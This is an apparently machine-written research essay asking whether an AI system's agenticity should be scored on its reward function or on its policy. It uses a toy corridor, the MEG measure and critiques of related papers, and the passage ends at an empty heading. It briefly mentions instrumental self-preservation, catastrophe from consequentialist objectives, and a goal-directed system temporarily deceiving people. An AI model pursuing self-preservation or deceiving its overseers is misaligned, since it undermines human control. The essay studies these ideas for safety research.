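# Whether agenticity is a property of a reward function or of the policy it induces

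## The question and the terms it needs

Agenticity is the degree to which something is an agent, meaning something that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. AI researchers also call it "agenticness" or "agency". Some of them want a score for it, because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue goals over many steps, and a score would let people compare systems and set limits. The score could describe the reward function, which is the rule that determines what the system gets credit for; the policy, which is the behaviour that maximising the reward produces; or the mechanism inside the system that generates the behaviour.

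Two toy machines can have different reward functions and still learn the same policy. Both start at the left end of a short corridor, and each has one button for moving left and another for moving right. The first machine gets reward for being at the right end of the corridor. The second gets reward for pressing the button for moving right, wherever it stands. After perfect training, both machines go right and keep pressing the same button once they reach the end. Someone who watches only their movements has no grounds for ranking one as more of an agent, but someone who reads the reward functions might well rank the first higher, because only its reward concerns an outcome that takes several steps to bring about.

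The question grew out of a list of open problems published in February 2025 by Joar Skalse, who works on the mathematics of reward functions. One problem was to define "agentic" preferences, roughly those that give rise to convergent instrumental goals. Such goals, like staying in operation or gaining resources, are useful for achieving most final goals. Skalse's framework represents preferences as reward functions, so his proposal already leans towards treating agenticity as a property of the reward function.

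### The corridor

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. It usually models a task as a Markov decision process. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) write this process as six items: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a distribution of starting states, a reward function and a discount.

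A state is a description of the situation that includes everything relevant to what happens next. The corridor has four states, numbered 0 to 3 from left to right, and the machine always starts in state 0. Its actions are left and right. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. Nothing in the corridor is random. Right moves the machine up one state and left moves it down one, except that left in state 0 and right in state 3 change nothing. The transition function is the environment in the narrow sense, the map of the corridor. A reward function that favours one behaviour on this map may favour a different one on a map that connects the same four states differently.

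A reward function, written R(s, a, s′), gives a number for each step from state s by action a to state s′. The two machines have these:

- The arrival reward pays 1 for every step that ends in state 3, and 0 otherwise.
- The button reward pays 1 for every press of right, and 0 otherwise.

The arrival reward keeps paying after the machine has arrived, because pressing right in state 3 is a step that ends in state 3.

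The contrast between rewarding a place and rewarding a button press is weaker than it looks. Skalse and Abate point out that, for any one transition function, you can replace a reward function of s, a and s′ with a function of s and a alone by averaging over the possible next states, and every policy keeps its value. On this map, the arrival reward is equivalent to a reward of 1 for pressing right in state 2 or state 3, but the equivalence can fail on another map. So anyone who thinks of the arrival reward as about a place is already considering what reward it would give in a different corridor.

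A policy gives, for each state, an action or the probability of each action. "Always right" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin in every state. To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole course of events. That number is the return, the sum of all the rewards with later ones scaled down by the discount γ:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward on the first step, r₁ the reward on the second, and so on. The discount γ in the corridor is 0.9, so a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the first step, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite, and a lower γ gives later rewards less weight. When the environment or the policy involves chance, the expected return is the average return over the possible outcomes. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return in a given environment.

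### One optimal policy for two reward functions

Under the arrival reward, always right earns nothing on its first two steps and 1 on every step from the third onwards. Under the button reward it earns 1 from the start. The returns from state 0 are therefore:

Arrival reward: 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 1 + 0.9³ × 1 + … = 0.81 / (1 − 0.9) = 8.1

Button reward: 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

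No policy can achieve a higher return in either case, because the machine needs at least three steps to reach state 3 and no step gives a reward above 1. The difference between 8.1 and 10 does not by itself matter for agenticity, since doubling every reward would double the return without changing the best behaviour.

The policy "always right" is also the only optimal policy for each reward function. The table gives the reward for each possible step, followed by the action value, which is the return from taking that action once and acting optimally afterward.

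| State | Action | Next state | Arrival reward | Button reward | Action value, arrival | Action value, button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.29 | 9 |
| 0 | right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 1 | left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.29 | 9 |
| 1 | right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 9 |
| 2 | right | 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | left | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | right | 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

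Pressing right has the higher action value in every state under both rewards. Pressing left in state 0, for instance, delays the arrival return of 8.1 by one step, which reduces its value to 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. Skalse and Abate reserve "optimal" for policies that take only the best actions in every state, including states the machine never visits. This stricter definition makes no difference here, because the policy of always pressing right visits all four states.

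The two reward functions do differ in how far ahead a machine must look to do well. A one-step-greedy agent picks the action with the highest immediate reward, as if its discount were 0. This is optimal on the button reward, where right gives 1 and left gives 0, so it presses right. On the arrival reward, both buttons give nothing in states 0 and 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer either, and it acts correctly only once it is in state 2 or state 3. Its return therefore depends on how it breaks ties. If it always breaks them in favour of left, it never leaves state 0 and its return is zero. If it tosses a fair coin, it moves between states 0 and 1 until it happens to reach state 2. Its expected returns from states 0 and 1, v₀ and v₁, then satisfy v₀ = 0.45v₀ + 0.45v₁ and v₁ = 0.45v₀ + 4.5, which gives v₀ ≈ 5.8 against the optimal 8.1.

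Nor do the reward functions agree about policies below the top. Compare always left with a policy that presses right in state 0 and left in state 1, so that the machine shuttles between the two. Under the arrival reward both policies earn nothing. Under the button reward always left still earns nothing, while shuttling earns 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … ≈ 5.3. The ranking of all policies by expected return is the policy ordering, and the arrival reward and the button reward share an optimal policy without sharing a policy ordering. (Some reward functions that look quite different share the whole ordering, as the arrival reward does with a variant called the shaped reward.)

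An observer who only sees a machine press right cannot tell which of the two rewards its designer used. Skalse and Abate treat this as a basic limit on inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour.

### What a score could attach to

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, note that "reinforcement learning" names both a class of problems and a class of methods for solving them, and they blame many confusions on the failure to keep the two apart. The same confusion can arise about agenticity. The reward function is part of the problem, and a designer can write it down before any machine exists. The policy is an answer to the problem. The mechanism is whatever computes that answer in a particular machine, and different mechanisms can compute the same policy. One engineer could build the policy "always right"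 as a wire that holds the right-hand button down. Another could store the action values from the table and have the machine look up the larger one in each state. A third could write a program that tries every sequence of three moves on an internal map, adds up the arrival reward, and makes the first move of the best sequence. (From state 0, three moves is the shortest search that finds any arrival reward.) All three machines press right forever, but most people would hesitate to call the wire an agent.

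The field's usual terminology obscures the difference, because textbooks call whatever selects the actions "the agent", even the wire. In *Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”*, Alex Turner objects to extending this habit to trained systems. He compares it to a detective who starts calling one of the suspects "criminal", and he prefers the neutral word "policy" until it is known whether the system plans or pursues goals. The phrase "one-step-greedy agent" is harmless as long as "agent" has only its textbook sense.

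Even people who start from one candidate drift to another. Skalse gave researchers he was mentoring a list of questions about whether a reward function is agentic and whether an agent must plan ahead to do well by it. *Joar questions* records one participant's answers. The participant replied in terms of the capacity to plan, and observed that an agent may value distant rewards highly and still have a purely reactive policy that heads for the nearest marker and ignores obstacles. That is a fair point, but it concerns the system rather than the reward function, which can make planning necessary for success without producing anything that plans.

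Existing attempts at measurement divide along similar lines. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) sorts them into behavioural methods, which test how well a goal predicts what a system does, and mechanistic methods, which look for goals in its internal states. One mechanistic study it discusses, by Xu and Rivera, also depends on the training objective. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on the internal activations of models trained on either sparse or dense objectives, and used the sparsity of the objective as the label for goal-directedness.

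The choice matters in practice because it determines what one must inspect to call a system an agent, and when. Anyone who has the reward function can score it before training, though they may also need a description of the environment. Testers can score a policy only once they can observe its behaviour, and the score depends on which situations they think to try. Scoring a mechanism requires access to the system's internals and a way to interpret them.

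Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did both of the later kinds of inspection on one system. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, navigate two-dimensional grids to a goal square, and compared its moves with the optimal policy. Then they trained probes, small models that try to read information from a network's activations, to recover the positions the model represented for itself and the goal, and the moves it planned. They examined activations as well as behaviour because a system may have the goal but lack the ability to achieve it, and a system with the wrong goal may behave well when that serves its purposes. When they placed a useless key on the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. We also can't tell from the moves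 alone whether the key had become something like a goal or merely disrupted the model's navigation.

Some authors already want to base rules on such measurements. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that assigns AI systems levels of intentionality and uses those levels as thresholds for managing risk. The lowest level on the protocol's scale for purpose combines a condition on the mechanism, the absence of any goal representation, with a condition on the policy, purely reactive behaviour. In the corridor, the wire lacks a goal representation and the searching program arguably has one, yet their button presses match at every step, so a tester would have to inspect their internals or alter the corridor to put them on different levels. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes limits on agency that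 vary by domain, insurance premiums that depend on measured agency, and hard ceilings, with the measurements taken from a model's internal representations.

Suppose a regulator imposed a ceiling on the reward function, measured by how far ahead a machine must look to do well. A developer whose machine exceeded the ceiling could replace the arrival reward with the button reward, retrain, and sell a machine that makes exactly the same moves in the corridor. If the ceiling applied to the policy instead, the swap would gain the developer nothing, but the wire and the searching program would get the same score. Yet if the goal were moved to the other end of the corridor, and the program's map and reward were updated to match, the program would turn round while the wire would keep pressing right.

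## The case for the reward function

Skalse's proposal ties agentic preferences to convergent instrumental goals, and the corridor is a small example. Under the arrival reward, the optimal return rises from 8.1 in state 0 to 9 in state 1 and 10 in states 2 and 3. State 1 offers no reward, but reaching it is useful because it is on the way to a state that does. Under the button reward, the optimal return is 10 in every state, so no state is more useful to reach than any other.

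State 1 is a means, but hardly a convergent one. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines a goal as convergent if an agent with a random utility function would probably choose the branch of a decision tree that serves it. That definition describes a whole population of preferences, so applying it to one reward function means asking whether its optimal policy pursues things that most other reward functions would favour too. Skalse doubts that every reward function's optimal policy does so, and he asks whether one could translate a reward function that gives rise to instrumental goals into one that does not. If someone found such a translation, designers could lower a system's agenticity before building it.

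Skalse's questions for the researchers he mentored apply to any definition. Is agenticity a yes-or-no matter or one of degree? How far ahead, if at all, does an agent need to plan to do well by the reward? How much harm does an occasional random action do, or a random change in the environment? The definition should also match intuition in a few simple cases, so he asked for false positives, meaning reward functions that fit the definition but do not seem agentic, and for false negatives. Two further questions concern how common agentic reward functions are, among all possible ones and among those that people have written for existing reinforcement learning environments. (The list also covers dependence on the environment and invariance to changes such as potential shaping.)

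On the first question, *Joar questions*, a set of one participant's unreviewed working notes, favors a scale with no limit in either direction, so that a system that wastes resources or plans to its own detriment could score below zero. Agenticity does seem to be a matter of degree. Each state added to the corridor delays the arrival reward by one step, and there is no obvious length at which to start calling the reward agentic.

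### Practical reasons for scoring the reward

If a reward function is scored before training, it can be changed without retraining a policy. The survey *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* looked for simpler defects in reward functions from published research on self-driving. It wrote the functions out in a standard form, applied eight sanity checks wherever it had enough information, and found flaws in nearly all of them. A test for agenticity could be added to such a checklist.

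A reward function is harder to read when it is a neural network. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes the common practice, in which developers collect people's choices between pairs of partial trajectories, fit a network that predicts the choices, and derive a reward function from the network. An inspector would then have to interpret a network even before developers began training the system with that reward.

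The reward function is also something designers choose. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that reward functions take up very little of a system's source code but have a massive influence on what the system does. His example is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing for a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the two signs were swapped, the same program would become extremely good at losing. Yet he estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, with the rest on how to maximise it. Byrnes wants researchers to find out which reward functions, if any, would lead a powerful system to care about people's welfare. He suspects that the brain's innate drives hold clues, since they produce compassion at least some of the time.

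Byrnes also points out that "negative reward for lying" is the same rule as "negative reward for getting caught lying", because the penalty can only follow a lie that someone or something detects. An inspector who scored the description would miss this, because the first sounds like a good rule and the second sounds like a bad one.

According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), practitioners often revise a reward function by trial and error until they get the behaviour they want, and choosing a good one takes a detailed understanding of the environment. In that case, the designer has chosen the reward for the policy it produces. A comment under *Reward Function Design*, the companion to Byrnes's call, distinguishes designing a reward function from designing a system's motivation. The commenter argues that someone who could write the right motivation perfectly in code might as well put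 it straight into the planner and delete the reinforcement learning.

The third practical argument is that a reward function can apply in new environments. Suppose someone adds a state 4 to the right-hand end of the corridor. A policy written for four states gives no action there, but the two reward functions still determine which plans are best. Under the button reward, the best plan is to press right forever, for a return of 10. The arrival reward counts every step that ends in state 3, so the best plan is now to step out of state 3 and back in repeatedly, for a return of 0.81 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.3. Pressing right forever would pass through state 3 once and earn 0.81. The two rewards therefore have different optimal policies in the longer corridor, although they shared one in the original.

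This argument depends on how the designer wrote the reward down. "Reward the agent for being in state 3" and "reward the agent for being at the right-hand end" are the same rule in the original corridor but different rules in the longer one. If the designer had supplied only a table of eight numbers, one for each state and action, it would have no entry for state 4 either. So the reward function extends to a new environment when the designer has described it in terms that also apply there.

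### Four candidate marks

Skalse tentatively suggests sparsity as the mark of an agentic reward function. A reward function is sparse if it rewards few of the possible steps. The idea is that a machine that is rarely rewarded must first take many unrewarded steps, and that instrumental goals arise there. The corridor has eight combinations of state and action. The arrival reward rewards two of them and the button reward four, so sparsity ranks the arrival reward as more agentic, which matches intuition.

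Counterexamples to this test are easy to find. A reward of 1 for pressing left in state 0, and nothing otherwise, is nonzero for only one of the eight state-action pairs. It is a false positive, because the machine starts in state 0 and can keep collecting the reward by pressing a single button. A reward of 1 for every press of left and 10 for every press of right in state 3 is a false negative. It is nonzero for five of the eight pairs, which makes it denser than the button reward, but to do well the machine has to pass up small, certain rewards and move to the far end, for a return of 72.9 against 10 for staying at the left and pressing left.

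Sparsity also changes for reasons that have little to do with the task. A reward that matches a task's true measure of success is often sparse, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes how experts replace such rewards with denser ones because systems learn faster from them. The score would drop when an engineer added hints to help the system learn, even if the aim stayed the same. Xu and Rivera's classifiers have the same weakness because they use sparsity as their label.

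The length of foresight that a reward requires is a better measure for these cases. It is the smallest number of moves a machine must search, from its starting state, to find the best first move. This number is one for the button reward, three for the arrival reward, and one for the reward for pressing left in state 0. It is four for the reward that makes staying at the left look better in the short term, because the machine first receives 10 on the fourth press.

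The participant's notes discuss the Bellman equation, which splits the value of an action into its immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows. Foresight is better measured by how much the choice of action changes the second term than by the size of that term. In state 0, under the button reward, what follows is worth 9 whichever button the machine presses, so the difference is zero. Under the arrival reward, it is worth 8.1 after pressing right and 7.29 after pressing left, a difference of 0.81. Comparing only the values for pressing right, 9 and 8.1, would make the button reward seem more far-sighted.

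A reward function can still require foresight without encouraging instrumental goals, or encourage them without requiring much foresight. A reward for getting out of a maze may require a very long search, but if the maze holds no resources and nothing can switch the machine off, the machine has no convergent goals to pursue. The notes give an example of the opposite, a bacterium that follows a chemical gradient. It senses whether the concentration is rising as it moves, but it has no model of itself or of where its movements will take it. A reward for each rise in concentration would require looking only one move ahead, yet a bacterium that earns a high reward gathers resources.

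A third mark is whether the function rewards outcomes or actions. Marklund and colleagues call a reward function "consequentialist" if it depends only on the outcome and "deontological" if it evaluates the agent's actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate what people do. Designers want consequentialist rewards because they can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. But leaving the method open also makes these rewards dangerous. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, virtually any fixed consequentialist objective leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophic outcomes, whereas random or simple behaviour is safe.

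They illustrate the contrast with a humanoid robot. If an untrained network chooses its movements, the robot falls over and lies there. If an untrained network supplies the reward function and a superintelligent robot maximises it, the robot may rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. This is perhaps the best single argument for looking at the reward function, because it shows that competent pursuit of an arbitrary goal is dangerous even though arbitrary behaviour is harmless. In the same model, however, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount averts the catastrophe and even produces valuable outcomes, so the danger depends on the agent's ability as well as the kind of reward.

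In the corridor, the arrival reward is about outcomes and the button reward is about actions, but this distinction depends on what counts as an outcome. Marklund and colleagues allow an outcome to be a whole trajectory of observations. The machine's sequence of positions reveals every press (staying put in state 0 means left, staying put in state 3 means right, and any other press moves it), so someone could rewrite the button reward as a reward for trajectories. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes defines a consequentialist desire as one about the state of the world after a plan is complete. Other desires may concern anything, including what happens during the plan. A system that wants humans to end up in control could take control now and hand it back much later, which a system that wants humans to remain in control could not do. Both desires could count as consequentialist for Marklund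 and colleagues, but only the first does for Byrnes.

Byrnes also shows why one might want to judge preferences rather than conduct. Imagine a restaurant customer who repeatedly pays a cent to swap one pizza for another and keeps ending up with the pizza they started with. The same swaps waste money if the customer cares about which pizza arrives, but give the customer what they want if they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth.

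Still, a reward for actions can give rise to an instrumental goal. Suppose the corridor also has a state in which the machine is off and pressing the button gives no reward. A machine trained on the button reward would lose its whole return of 10 by entering that state, so its optimal policy avoids it, as does the optimal policy for the arrival reward. By Skalse's intuition, the button reward would then look agentic, at least in this version of the corridor.

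The last mark is how much return a random slip loses. Under the button reward, one wrong press loses 10% of the optimal return in every state. Under the arrival reward, it loses 10% in states 0 and 3 but 19% in states 1 and 2, where the machine has to make up two steps. If the machine presses the wrong button one time in ten, it loses 10% of its return under the button reward and about 15% under the arrival reward, so this mark ranks the two rewards in the right order, though by a small margin.

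Unfortunately, slips also matter less as the machine gives more weight to the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, one wrong press in state 0 reduces the total discounted reward by only 1% under either reward function, because the machine loses little from a short delay. And if pressing left in state 0 permanently wrecked the machine, one slip there would lose everything under both. The loss from a slip seems to measure how forgiving the environment is at least as much as how agentic the reward function is.

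### Kapelko's ideal agentic objective

A definition could also describe an ideal agentic objective and score other reward functions by how close they come to it. Kapelko (2026) attempts this in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*. The idea appeared earlier in a project at SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. *Metric of agency*, a page in the project's unreviewed notes, first counts any function as agentic if it contains a drive for curiosity or for control. It then rejects this definition because the rest of the function could be anything, and uses distance from an ideal instead. *References*, another page of the notes, lists a joint work with Skalse done at SPAR, called "Defining Agentic Preferences". Kapelko is the sole author of the 2026 paper, though, so it should not be taken as Skalse's own answer.

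The ideal combines curiosity, C, with empowerment, E. Leaving aside a third term for any optimisers that arise inside the system, Kapelko's formula is

A = αC + βE

C = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

E = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

α and β are weights, p(x) is the true probability of an event, and q(x) is the probability that the agent's model assigns to it. C is therefore large when the model predicts badly. In the third line, Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions and Sₜ₊ₙ is the state that follows it. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about that state, and the maximum is over the ways of choosing actions. An agent has high empowerment when it can reliably reach many different states.

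To connect the formula with Skalse's intuition, Kapelko assigns each of six instrumental goals, including self-preservation and acquiring resources, to curiosity, empowerment or both. He then proposes to translate A into a reward function and score other rewards by their STARC distance from it, which depends on how differently the two rewards rank policies. A reward for making paperclips has no explicit term for curiosity or empowerment, but it could be close to the one derived from A if policies that make many paperclips also tend to be curious and powerful.

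The signs do not fit this plan. Kapelko presents A as a loss for an agent to minimise. Minimising C makes sense, since it improves the agent's predictions. But E enters with a plus sign, so with positive weights an agent that minimises A also minimises its own empowerment. In the corridor with an off state, the machine has no influence once it is off, so E is zero there. The formula as written would therefore favour switching off over self-preservation. A minus sign in front of E would fix this.

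Even with that repair, the score can't rank the arrival reward against the button reward in the original corridor. A machine with the map predicts every step perfectly, so C is zero everywhere. Empowerment is the same in all four states, because one press always leads to one of two places, two presses to one of three, and three or more to any of the four. The ideal objective therefore rates all policies equally. Kapelko's distance divides each reward by a measure of its size, such as the gap between the returns of its best and worst policies. That size is zero for the ideal objective, so neither reward can be compared with it.

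Curiosity is also hard to fit into a theory about reward functions. Byrnes notes that almost every reward in the literature, with curiosity as an exception, depends only on visible behaviour and the state of the world. The same step from the same state surprises an agent early in training but not later, so the curiosity term C can't be written as R(s, a, s′) unless the state includes what the agent has learned. Kapelko's ideal for scoring reward functions therefore already describes part of the agent's mechanism.

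Other steps are weaker still. Kapelko calls C a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the formula is for cross-entropy, though the two are equal when one outcome is certain. Kapelko also claims that A is convex but argues only that it is smooth. This gap matters more, because the argument that training will quickly produce agency relies on convexity. Even the smoothness is doubtful, since taking a maximum can create corners, as the maximum of x and −x does at zero. The argument also uses theorems about how large a network must be to approximate a function, but those theorems do not establish how quickly training will find the approximation.

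Kapelko answers Skalse's question about what share of reward functions are agentic. He represents a reward function by its values on n inputs, each between 0 and M, and counts it as agentic if every value lies within ε of the ideal. The share is then about (2ε/M)ⁿ. He sets ε to 10⁻³⁶⁰, which he gets by putting 10 billion parameters and 20 layers into a theorem about the minimum size of a network. But that number describes the best precision such a network could reach, not how close to the ideal a reward must be to count as agentic. Using it for ε also makes agentic rewards rarer whenever someone builds a larger network.

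The calculation also uses nothing specific to agency. If a reward function for the corridor has eight random values between 0 and 1, the chance that all eight fall within 0.05 of the arrival reward is 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. The chance is the same for the button reward and similar for any other single reward function. Some theorems on instrumental convergence even support the opposite conclusion, since they show that most reward functions favour power in certain environments, and Kapelko acknowledges that his estimate leaves the environment out. The participant's notes don't estimate what share of the reward functions people have actually written are agentic, and only suggest comparing them by STARC distance.

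## The case for the policy

People readily credit bacteria, football teams and governments with goals, though nobody wrote a reward function for any of them. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues count them all as agents to some degree, because each acts as if it were trying to steer the world in a particular direction. Unlike a score for reward functions, a score for behaviour covers such systems, along with any trained system whose developer keeps the training reward secret.

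The main argument for scoring the policy is that a system affects the world only through what it does. If the corridor machine's right-hand button opened a floodgate, the flood would be the same whether the designer had used the arrival reward or the button reward.

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, argued for this view in a post titled *Goal-directedness is behavioral, not structural*. He later called his early thinking confused and restated the argument in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*. People worry about goal-directed systems, he argues, because of what such systems might do, such as pursuing convergent instrumental goals, and he wants to know which behaviours cause this worry. Even someone who preferred to define goal-directedness by internal structure would choose a structure that produces certain behaviours, so identifying those behaviours would help them too.

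Shimi doesn't deny that systems have beliefs and desires. He also expects inspectors will need to know about a system's structure, since that is probably the only practical way to find out what it will do. He thinks the main way he could be wrong is if nobody can describe the range of behaviours precisely.

A commenter also objected that a goal-directed system could temporarily behave in any way it is physically capable of, for instance to deceive someone. Shimi replied that it must eventually behave in a goal-directed way to achieve its goal. This answers the objection to the definition, because a policy includes what the system does in states after the deception. It is less useful to a tester, who has to stop observing the system at some point.

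### The intentional stance

Shimi favours the intentional stance, an approach named by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking this stance towards a system means treating it as having beliefs and desires and predicting that it will act on them. People do this with a chess program when they expect it to protect its queen. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises Dennett's view as saying that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

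On this view, agenticity comes in degrees, because predictions can be more or less accurate, and it depends partly on who is predicting. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, take the stance to imply that whether a system is a goal-directed agent has no observer-independent answer. Rajcic and Søgaard likewise conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Still, two testers who agree on which goals to consider and which rival explanations to compare them with will get the same score.

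According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a system is goal-directed in the behavioural sense if explanations that involve goals predict its actions better than other explanations do. The result depends heavily on which other explanations are considered. The wire that holds down the right-hand button passes this test if the only alternative is a coin toss, but it is less likely to pass if the alternatives include "it always presses right".

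Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor and Shane Legg built the comparison into a formula in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They ask how probable a system's record of observations and actions would be if it were an agent, and how probable if it were a mere device. In Xu and Rivera's summary, the calculation is:

M_agent = Σ w(u) × P(record | near-optimal policy for u)

M_device = Σ w(d) × P(record | device d)

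P(agent | record) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

The first sum runs over possible utility functions u, which assign numbers to outcomes much as reward functions do, and the second runs over possible devices d. Each w is a weight, which can be larger for utility functions with shorter descriptions. The last line assumes that agent and device were equally likely at the start.

Suppose the corridor machine presses right three times from state 0. Suppose also that an agent's goal is equally likely to be the left end or the right end, and that an agent presses the best button for its goal 95% of the time. M_agent is then ½ × (0.95³ + 0.05³) ≈ 0.43. If the only possible device is a fair coin, M_device is 0.125 and the machine is an agent with probability 77%. Adding a device that always presses right and one that always presses left, with all three weighted equally, raises M_device to 0.375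 and lowers the probability of an agent to 53%. After ten presses of right, that probability is 47%, because an agent is increasingly likely to have slipped, while the device that always presses right never does.

The 47% seems sensible for the wire, but the searching program gets the same figure because it presses the same buttons. Orseau, McGregor and Legg tested their method only in small grid worlds.

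### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues compare the hypothesis that a policy pursues a goal with only one alternative, that it acts at random. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better the policy can be predicted by assuming that it pursues a given utility function.

To calculate it, one needs to know what a system pursuing the utility function U would do. Assuming that it acts perfectly would rule out clumsy agents. So for each expected utility that some policy could attain, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that attains it. (Randomness here is entropy, and choosing the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its level of success.) This produces a family of model policies, from the worst possible to the best. In a Markov decision process they have the form

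π_β(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

where Q is a smoothed version of the action value, which depends on β, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s. The number β measures how rational the model policy is. At zero it chooses at random, at plus infinity it takes only the best actions, and at minus infinity it takes only the worst.

The score of a policy π is then

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/|A|) ) ]

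The sum runs over the decisions in an episode, |A| is the number of available actions, and E_π averages over what happens when the system follows π. The first logarithm is high when the model policy gave a high probability to the action the system took. The second is the score of a random guess.

Their simplest example is a mouse that moves towards cheese, placed to its left or right, 80% of the time. The model policy that best predicts the mouse also does so 80% of the time. It assigns the mouse's moves an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

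The search for the best β starts with a guess. If the real policy's expected utility is higher than the model policy's, β goes up, and if it is lower, β goes down. This finds the best fit because prediction accuracy, as a function of β, has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck.

MacDermott and colleagues prove several properties of the score:

- Multiplying the utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged.
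- The score is never negative. A random policy scores zero, and a policy that is the only optimal one gets the maximum, which is log |A| for each decision.
- If the system's decisions cannot affect the utility, the score is zero.
- If decisions affect a later variable only through an earlier one, the policy is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier variable as towards the later one.

The first property makes MEG better than a simpler method that fixes β at 1. For a mouse that always moves towards the cheese, that method gives an average log probability of −0.13 under the original utilities and −0.018 when the utilities double, which wrongly suggests that the mouse has become more purposeful. But multiplying the utilities by −1 also leaves MEG unchanged, so a policy that does as badly as possible scores as high as one that does as well as possible. MacDermott and colleagues suggest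 making the score negative whenever a policy does worse than random, though they leave this out for simplicity.

Because of the last property, a tester doesn't need to look arbitrarily far ahead to find evidence of a goal. In the paper's example, an agent that is goal-directed towards next week must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow. For the same reason, the score can't show whether the system is aiming for tomorrow or next week.

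### MEG in the corridor

MEG needs a few adjustments before it applies to the corridor. Here the machine starts in state 0 and stops after three presses, with no discount, because the version of MEG for Markov decision processes has a fixed number of steps and no discounting. That version also makes utility depend only on states, but here utility depends on button presses too, as the general definition allows. The arrival reward is then 1 if right is pressed all three times and 0 otherwise, because no other sequence reaches state 3 in time. The button reward gives 1 for each press of right.

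| Policy | MEG, arrival reward | MEG, button reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Fair coin | 0 | 0 |
| Always left | 0.13 | 2.08 |

Always pressing right gets the maximum score of 3 × log 2 under both rewards, because it is the only policy that earns the highest return under each. Longer runs give the same result, at 0.69 per press, and so would restoring the discount. With only two presses, the machine could not earn any arrival reward, so the score for that reward would be zero. With three or more presses, the two reward functions get equal MEG scores as explanations of a machine that always presses right.

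The button reward and the arrival reward predict different behaviour once the machine makes mistakes. Under the button reward, each press is a separate chance to earn something, and one of the model policies behaves exactly like a machine that presses right 80% of the time. Under the arrival reward, a single wrong press makes success impossible within three presses, so the model policy presses at random afterwards, while the real machine keeps favouring right. The arrival reward therefore predicts the machine less well, and on a run this short the button reward gives the higher score, even though most people would call the arrival reward more agentic.

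The bottom row shows the effect of counting failure as success. The always-left policy is the worst possible policy under the button reward, yet it gets the maximum score. Under the arrival reward, it is only one of seven equally bad sequences of presses, so its failure could easily be an accident.

Easier goals lower the score for a similar reason. If the reward were 1 for finishing in either state 2 or state 3, the machine could also succeed by pressing left once and then right twice. Always pressing right would then be one of two optimal sequences out of eight, and its score would drop from 2.08 to log 4, or 1.39.

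MacDermott and colleagues measured goal-directedness in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without entering the cliff squares along the top row, while wind sometimes pushes it an extra square up. For goals one, two, three and four squares wide, an optimal policy scored 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 respectively. They report that goal-directedness fell as the task became easier, but the score rose when the goal widened from three squares to four.

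They also made the agent act at random some of the time. With 10% random moves, the score for the environment's own reward was 2.4, with 50% it was 0.20, and with 90% it was close to zero. The 2.4 is surprisingly low for an agent that acts optimally nine times in ten. This is probably because MEG's model policies make mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose little, while this agent was as likely to move at random next to the cliff as anywhere else.

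### When the goal is unknown

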